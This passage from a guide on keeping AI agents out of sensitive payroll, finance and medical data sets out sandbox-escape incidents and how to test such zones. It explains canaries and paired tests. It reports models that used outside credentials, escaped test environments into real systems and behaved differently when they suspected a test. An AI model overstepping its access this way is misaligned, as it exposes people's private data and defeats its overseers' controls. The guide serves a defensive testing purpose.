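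This kind of zone should reduce usefulness relatively little, because the traders already had to work without the information. But it prevents the bank from using one agent that searches everything. Sometimes a bank's compliance staff let a trader learn about a deal and then restrict what they may trade. An agent is easier to handle in one respect, because the bank can create a new one for the deal and delete its memory afterwards.

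An agent loses much more of its usefulness when it is excluded from ordinary accounts. Bookkeeping needs exact amounts, and one missing invoice can keep a month's accounts from balancing. The owner of the 20-person company might give the agent read-only access to invoices and bank transactions, replace account numbers with placeholders, and require approval for every payment. The agent could then match invoices to payments but not move money on its own. Anthropic made a similar choice when it changed financial sites from blocked to available with permission.

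If the bank statement lists each employee's monthly pay by name, an AI agent that can read the accounts can still see the salaries the payroll zone was meant to hide. If the payroll service paid employees from a separate account, the main statement would show a single monthly total instead.

### Medicine

In the United States, HIPAA's minimum necessary rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use, share or request only the health information they need for a given purpose. A billing agent, for example, may need dates and procedure codes but not a therapist's notes.

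The rule doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests information to treat a patient, or when someone discloses information to a provider for that purpose. Lawmakers had good reason to exempt treatment, because a doctor often can't know which part of a record matters before reading it.

The exception covers only requests and disclosures, so it doesn't give every agent in a hospital access to everything. For internal use, the hospital still has to decide which staff need which records, though it can decide that the people treating a patient need the full record. A hospital also shouldn't assume that the exception covers all the data it sends to an AI supplier, because the supplier isn't a healthcare provider.

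Studies of doctors give some idea of how incomplete records affect care, though they concern people, not AI agents. Tierney and colleagues (2015), in *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records*, let 105 patients at an American primary care clinic hide parts of their records. Staff could override the restriction when they thought it necessary. Over six months, they did so for six of the 43 returning patients who had hidden something. In a survey, 71% of the staff who responded thought such restrictions would make care worse.

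The low number of overrides could mean that the hidden data rarely mattered, or that staff were too busy to look. The study recorded staff behaviour and opinions but didn't test whether patients' health suffered.

*Missing Clinical Information During Primary Care Visits* (Smith et al., 2005) surveyed 253 clinicians about 1,614 visits. They reported missing information in 13.6% of the visits, most often laboratory results. In 44% of those cases, they thought the gap was at least somewhat likely to harm the patient. Nobody had withheld the information on purpose, and the figures are the clinicians' own judgements.

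An agent would probably cope worse than these doctors did. A doctor who suspects a gap can ask the patient or override the restriction. If an agent recommends a painkiller without access to the patient's addiction history, it may have no sign that anything is missing, and a doctor who trusts the recommendation may not check. The hospital should either let the agent read everything relevant to the treatment or not use it for that decision.

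Scheduling and billing are different because they need only a few fields, which the hospital can list in advance. Replacing real data with invented data is a poor choice for any task related to treatment, because false health details badly affected answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The same control can therefore work well in one area and badly in another:

| Option | HR | Finance | Medicine |
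|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction or placeholders | Suits CVs and complaints, though the remaining details may identify someone | Suits account numbers, but hiding amounts prevents most calculations | Suits billing and scheduling, but can make treatment advice dangerous |
| Read-only access | Prevents mistaken pay changes but exposes salaries | Suits matching invoices to payments | Protects the record from errors but exposes all of it |
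| Aggregates | Suits budgets at larger employers | Suits forecasts but not bookkeeping | Suits planning staff and beds, but not treating a patient |
| Approval | Suits letters and pay changes | Suits payments | Suits draft notes and orders that a clinician has time to check |

### How much should an organisation exclude?

The best argument for a broad zone is that narrow controls require someone to predict what will be sensitive. Redaction misses details, an agent can work out a salary from two averages, and a model that has read a secret may repeat it. A broad zone also needs fewer decisions, because the owner can exclude everything in HR with one rule. With AgentLeak's filter, someone has to choose the fields for each task and revisit those choices whenever the tasks change.

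However, each folder added to the zone further limits the useful work an agent can do, and the added protection tends to shrink. For example, once salary records are excluded, excluding the holiday calendar as well might add little protection. With a very broad zone, the agent also gives more incomplete answers, and employees have more reason to find another tool. The experiments with limited data and individual permits suggest that an agent can remain nearly as useful under well-chosen restrictions.

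I wouldn't treat all sensitive data the same way. The owner of the 20-person company can exclude sick notes and disciplinary files completely, because the agent rarely needs them.

An agent would keep much of its usefulness for payroll without reading anyone's salary if it had the payroll total for budgets and a list of payslips that need attention. The accounts can stay outside the no-AI zone, because an agent that can't read invoices can't do the bookkeeping. Placeholders can replace account numbers, and payments can require approval.

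## How can an organisation test whether a zone holds?

An organisation can test a no-AI zone by planting fake records in it, giving the agent ordinary work, and then searching all the agent's output for those records. This catches copying well but misses paraphrases and inference, which need a different test. Even if hundreds of runs turn up no fake records, the zone may still leak occasionally.

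The 20-person company should do this on a copy of its system, with invented payroll data and outgoing email switched off. If the zone failed during a test on the real system, the test would leak someone's salary.

### Trying every route

The owner first lists every way the agent could reach payroll and tries each one:

| Route | What to try |
|---|---|
| File tools | Open, search and attach a payroll file |
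| Shell | Open the same file with a command, then with a script |
| Search | Ask for a phrase that appears only in a payroll file |
| Email | Ask about a message with a payslip attached, including one in Sent Items |
| Browser | Open the payroll service |
| Memory | Ask in a new conversation about a salary from an earlier one |
| Other agents | Have the general office agent ask the payroll agent for a salary |

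A person can do many of these checks without the model, by using the agent's account and tools to request the file directly. This should come first because a model may not try to open the file. If the office manager asks for a payslip and the agent declines, she still doesn't know whether the deny rule would have blocked the agent.

A direct check also needs few repeats. If the file server denies the agent's account access today, it should do the same tomorrow unless someone changes the settings or the software. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so testing it takes many more attempts.

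### Planting canaries

The company could add a canary, or unique fake record, to the zone, such as a payslip for an invented employee named Orla Quenstrand who earns $83,417. If that name or number appears in one of the agent's answers, it must have come from the zone.

Each location needs its own canary, such as one in the salary spreadsheet, one in a payslip and one in a sent email, so that the owner can tell where a leak began. The canaries also need the same labels and permissions as the real records, or the test will check the wrong rule. If the company later plants canaries in its live system, it should keep them out of the pay run, since payroll software might try to pay Orla.

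The owner should plant some canaries in the folder before excluding it, and give the index, the answer cache and the agent's memory time to pick them up. After the exclusion, the owner can check how long the canaries keep appearing. This measures the exposure from old copies, which canaries planted later would miss.

The owner should also put one canary in an ordinary folder and ask the agent about it. If the agent can't find it, the index probably hasn't picked up the new files, so a clean result for payroll doesn't show that the zone holds.

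### Giving the agent a reason to look

Next, the agent needs a task that payroll data would make easier. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe how Anthropic does this with its own models. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. According to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, the tasks may add pressure such as urgency, but they never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems.

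The owner could ask the agent to draft next year's staff budget, or to explain why the bank balance fell in June. The request shouldn't mention the payroll folder. The owner should also give the agent some tasks unrelated to pay, to check that the zone hasn't broken them.

Afterwards, an ordinary program searches for the canaries. El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven places where an agent's data can end up: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, memory, logs, and files the agent creates. The company should add its caches and search index to that list. The program should also look for obvious variants, such as "83.4k", and it has to extract the text from screenshots before searching them.

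### What canaries miss

A search for $83,417 misses the leak if the agent writes that "one of the designers earns far more than the rest". AgentLeak's detector missed most leaks until a language model also judged the meaning of the text. The company can use such a judge on its test results because the records are fake, but on real logs the judge would itself be an AI reading payroll data.

Canaries are even worse at detecting inference. Orla doesn't exist, so no quarterly report or calendar entry reflects her pay, and an agent has nothing to infer it from. The zone could pass every canary test while the agent worked out the newcomer's $79,000 salary from two averages.

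### The paired test

In a paired test, the owner runs the same task with two different sets of values in the zone and compares the results. If the zone holds, changing the values should not change the results. This applies the principle of noninterference to a working system. The test can detect a leak even when the agent never writes the secret down.

Suppose the senior designer earns $61,000 in one version of the payroll and $91,000 in the other. The owner lets the agent use the payroll total for budgets, so the total has to be the same in both versions. The simplest way to do this is to swap the designer's salary with the operations manager's. The owner then asks the agent, "Is our senior designer paid above the market rate?"

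One run of each version isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to identical questions. The owner could run each version 50 times and count how often the agent answers yes. Here are two possible results:

| "Yes" when the salary is $61,000 | "Yes" when the salary is $91,000 | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 50 | 24 of 50 | About two times in three |
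| 12 of 50 | 30 of 50 | Less than once in 1,000 |

To calculate the last column, a program shuffles all 100 answers, splits them into two random groups of 50 and records the gap between the groups, then repeats this thousands of times. If random groups often differ by as much as the real ones, the test provides no evidence of a leak. In the second row, random groups almost never differ that much, so the salary is probably reaching the agent somehow.

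With 50 runs of each version, the test will often miss a gap of less than 20 percentage points. Finding a weaker influence takes more runs. A different question might also reveal a leak that this one doesn't.

The owner also has to rebuild the index, the caches and the memory for each version. If both versions use last month's index, the agent might repeat the old salary in every run. The two sets of answers would then match, and the zone would appear to hold.

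Swapping two salaries doesn't change the averages, so the swap can't show whether the agent is inferring salaries from them. To test for that, the owner needs another pair of datasets in which only the newcomer's pay differs, with the quarterly reports recalculated to match. If the agent's answers change with the newcomer's pay, the reports reveal too much.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 test tasks and no canary appears. If each run leaks with probability p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

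(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A leak rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. But a 1% rate would mean about 100 leaks in 10,000 runs. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit per run | Leaks this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
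| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

The earlier cost calculation used an assumed rate of one leak in 2,000 payroll tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the organisation would need about 6,000 test runs without a leak.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but if an answer cache is on, the software may repeat the first run's answer 299 times. The owner should start each run from the same clean state, and separately test whether information carries over between conversations.

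Repeating a few tasks many times also gives weaker evidence than running many different tasks. If the owner runs 30 tasks ten times each, and whether a leak happens depends mostly on the task, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 30 independent runs. The limit is then closer to 10% than to 1%. Any such limit applies only to the kind of work in the test.

One leak in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. It also shows that a route exists, which matters more than the percentage. After closing the route, the owner has to restart the count because the earlier runs tested a different system.

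### How often agents exceed their limits

Agents sometimes go beyond what their users have allowed, though the best recent models do it much less. In Anthropic's tests in a weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

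Two weeks later, Anthropic published the Siren results, which look different from the launch figures. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports misuse in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests for the latest models and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Siren separately records whether a model tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so without reasonable authorisation. The lower percentages cover only unauthorised use, so the launch figures may have counted any use.

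The broadest count is the most relevant for a no-AI zone, because the zone fails as soon as the agent reads the file. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios by that count. The tests were deliberately tempting and ran with the usual product safeguards off, and Anthropic warns against treating the results as real-world probabilities. The results still suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on a good model to leave an open folder alone.

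Siren also provides some of the best evidence for written instructions. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits to the model, and told it to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Even if each of those five models faced 1,700 independent scenarios, a result of zero would not rule out a true rate of almost 0.2%, and the scenarios may not have been independent because they shared only 26 sandboxes.

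The UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the exercise in nine runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. This was a capable model under unusually loose restrictions, as the institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. An office agent that sorts mail should go beyond its task far less often.

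Rates in monitored use are much lower. In a document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one kind of overreach in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is a single output, and one task can take many. If a fault occurs in one run in 10,000, a test of 300 runs has only about a 3% chance of catching it.

According to the same document, an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated this low severity, but an organisation with payroll data in those files would have to count it as a failure of the zone.

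Failures have also reached other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported that several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems.

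Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by one partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anyone testing a zone should therefore check that the test system is cut off from the internet before starting the agent.

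### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

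The same post fairly objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The 3.1% figure is too low if the model is more careful when it suspects a test, but too high if it takes more liberties because it assumes that nothing in a test is real.

The company can make its test harder to recognise. A file called "CANARY_TEST_01" in an otherwise empty folder gives the test away, so the fake payroll should look like a real one, with dull file names and a few untidy spreadsheets. The owner can also leave some canaries in the live zone permanently and search the agent's normal output for them, so that the agent's everyday work also tests the zone.

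This problem affects only the parts of a zone that depend on the model's choices. A file server blocks the agent's account whether or not the model suspects a test, which is another reason to test the barriers directly.

### When to test again

The owner should repeat the test after any change to the model, the agent's software, its connectors or the company's policies. A better model won't necessarily stay out of the zone more reliably. Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to block.

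A supplier can also break a zone without the customer changing anything. A daily check of a canary in Sent Items could have revealed the Copilot fault of early 2026 before Microsoft's notice. Direct checks are quick enough for a script to run every night, while the longer tests with the model can wait for a new version. After a policy change, the owner should test immediately and again a few days later, because some policies take that long to start working.

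### Responding to a failure

Suppose a real salary, not a canary, appears in the agent's answer to the junior designer. The owner should act in this order:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, including tokens for connected services. This cuts off access even if nobody yet knows which route failed. If the agent read any passwords or keys, replace those too.
2. Save the logs before deleting anything, because they may be the only record of where the salary went.
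3. Find the derived copies. Start from the moment the agent read the salary, and follow every answer, message, memory entry and file that came afterwards. Then search for the salary itself, in case the logs are incomplete.
4. Delete the copies from memory, indexes, caches and shared files, and ask outside suppliers to delete theirs. Once it is safe to reconnect the agent, check that the salary is gone.
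5. Notify the people affected. The senior designer should hear about the leak from the owner and not from a colleague.
6. Close the route, add it to the test and run the whole test again.

The law may also require the company to tell a regulator. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

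### Logs, and the danger of keeping them

None of this works without good logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, lists what a record of a run can contain: instructions, searches, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations, messages between agents, actions and final answers. The links between these items matter as much as the items. If the log shows a salary in memory but not which document it came from, the owner can delete that entry but can't tell which route failed.

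The log for a no-AI zone should also record refused requests, because they show that the agent is trying to gain access even when the barrier blocks it. Each entry should include the model version and the policy in force at the time.

The agent must not be able to change its own logs, or it could erase the evidence of a failure. Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed have a documented way to detect tampering.

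A review can easily miss something, as Anthropic's own search did. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering files to share with an outside evaluator. It then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no other incident as serious.

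The fourth incident dated from January. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had nothing left to search by August.

But long, detailed logs also store sensitive data. If the payroll agent's log includes everything it read, it soon holds a second copy of the payroll, and anyone who searches the log for a leaked salary may leave that salary in the search history. Like the payroll agent's reasoning text, these logs belong inside the zone, with a fixed deletion date and access for very few people. Having an ordinary AI agent review them, as Anthropic did, would breach the zone again.

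The company can reduce the risk by logging a document's identifier instead of its text. For each sensitive value, it can also store a fingerprint, which is a code that a program computes from the value and can later compare with other text. An ordinary fingerprint protects a salary poorly, because someone could compute the code for every plausible salary and look for a match. A keyed fingerprint also depends on a secret key, which prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

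Like canaries, fingerprints match exact copies but miss paraphrases. Somebody has to read the full text to find a paraphrase, so the company may want to keep the text for a few weeks and the identifiers for a year or more. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.
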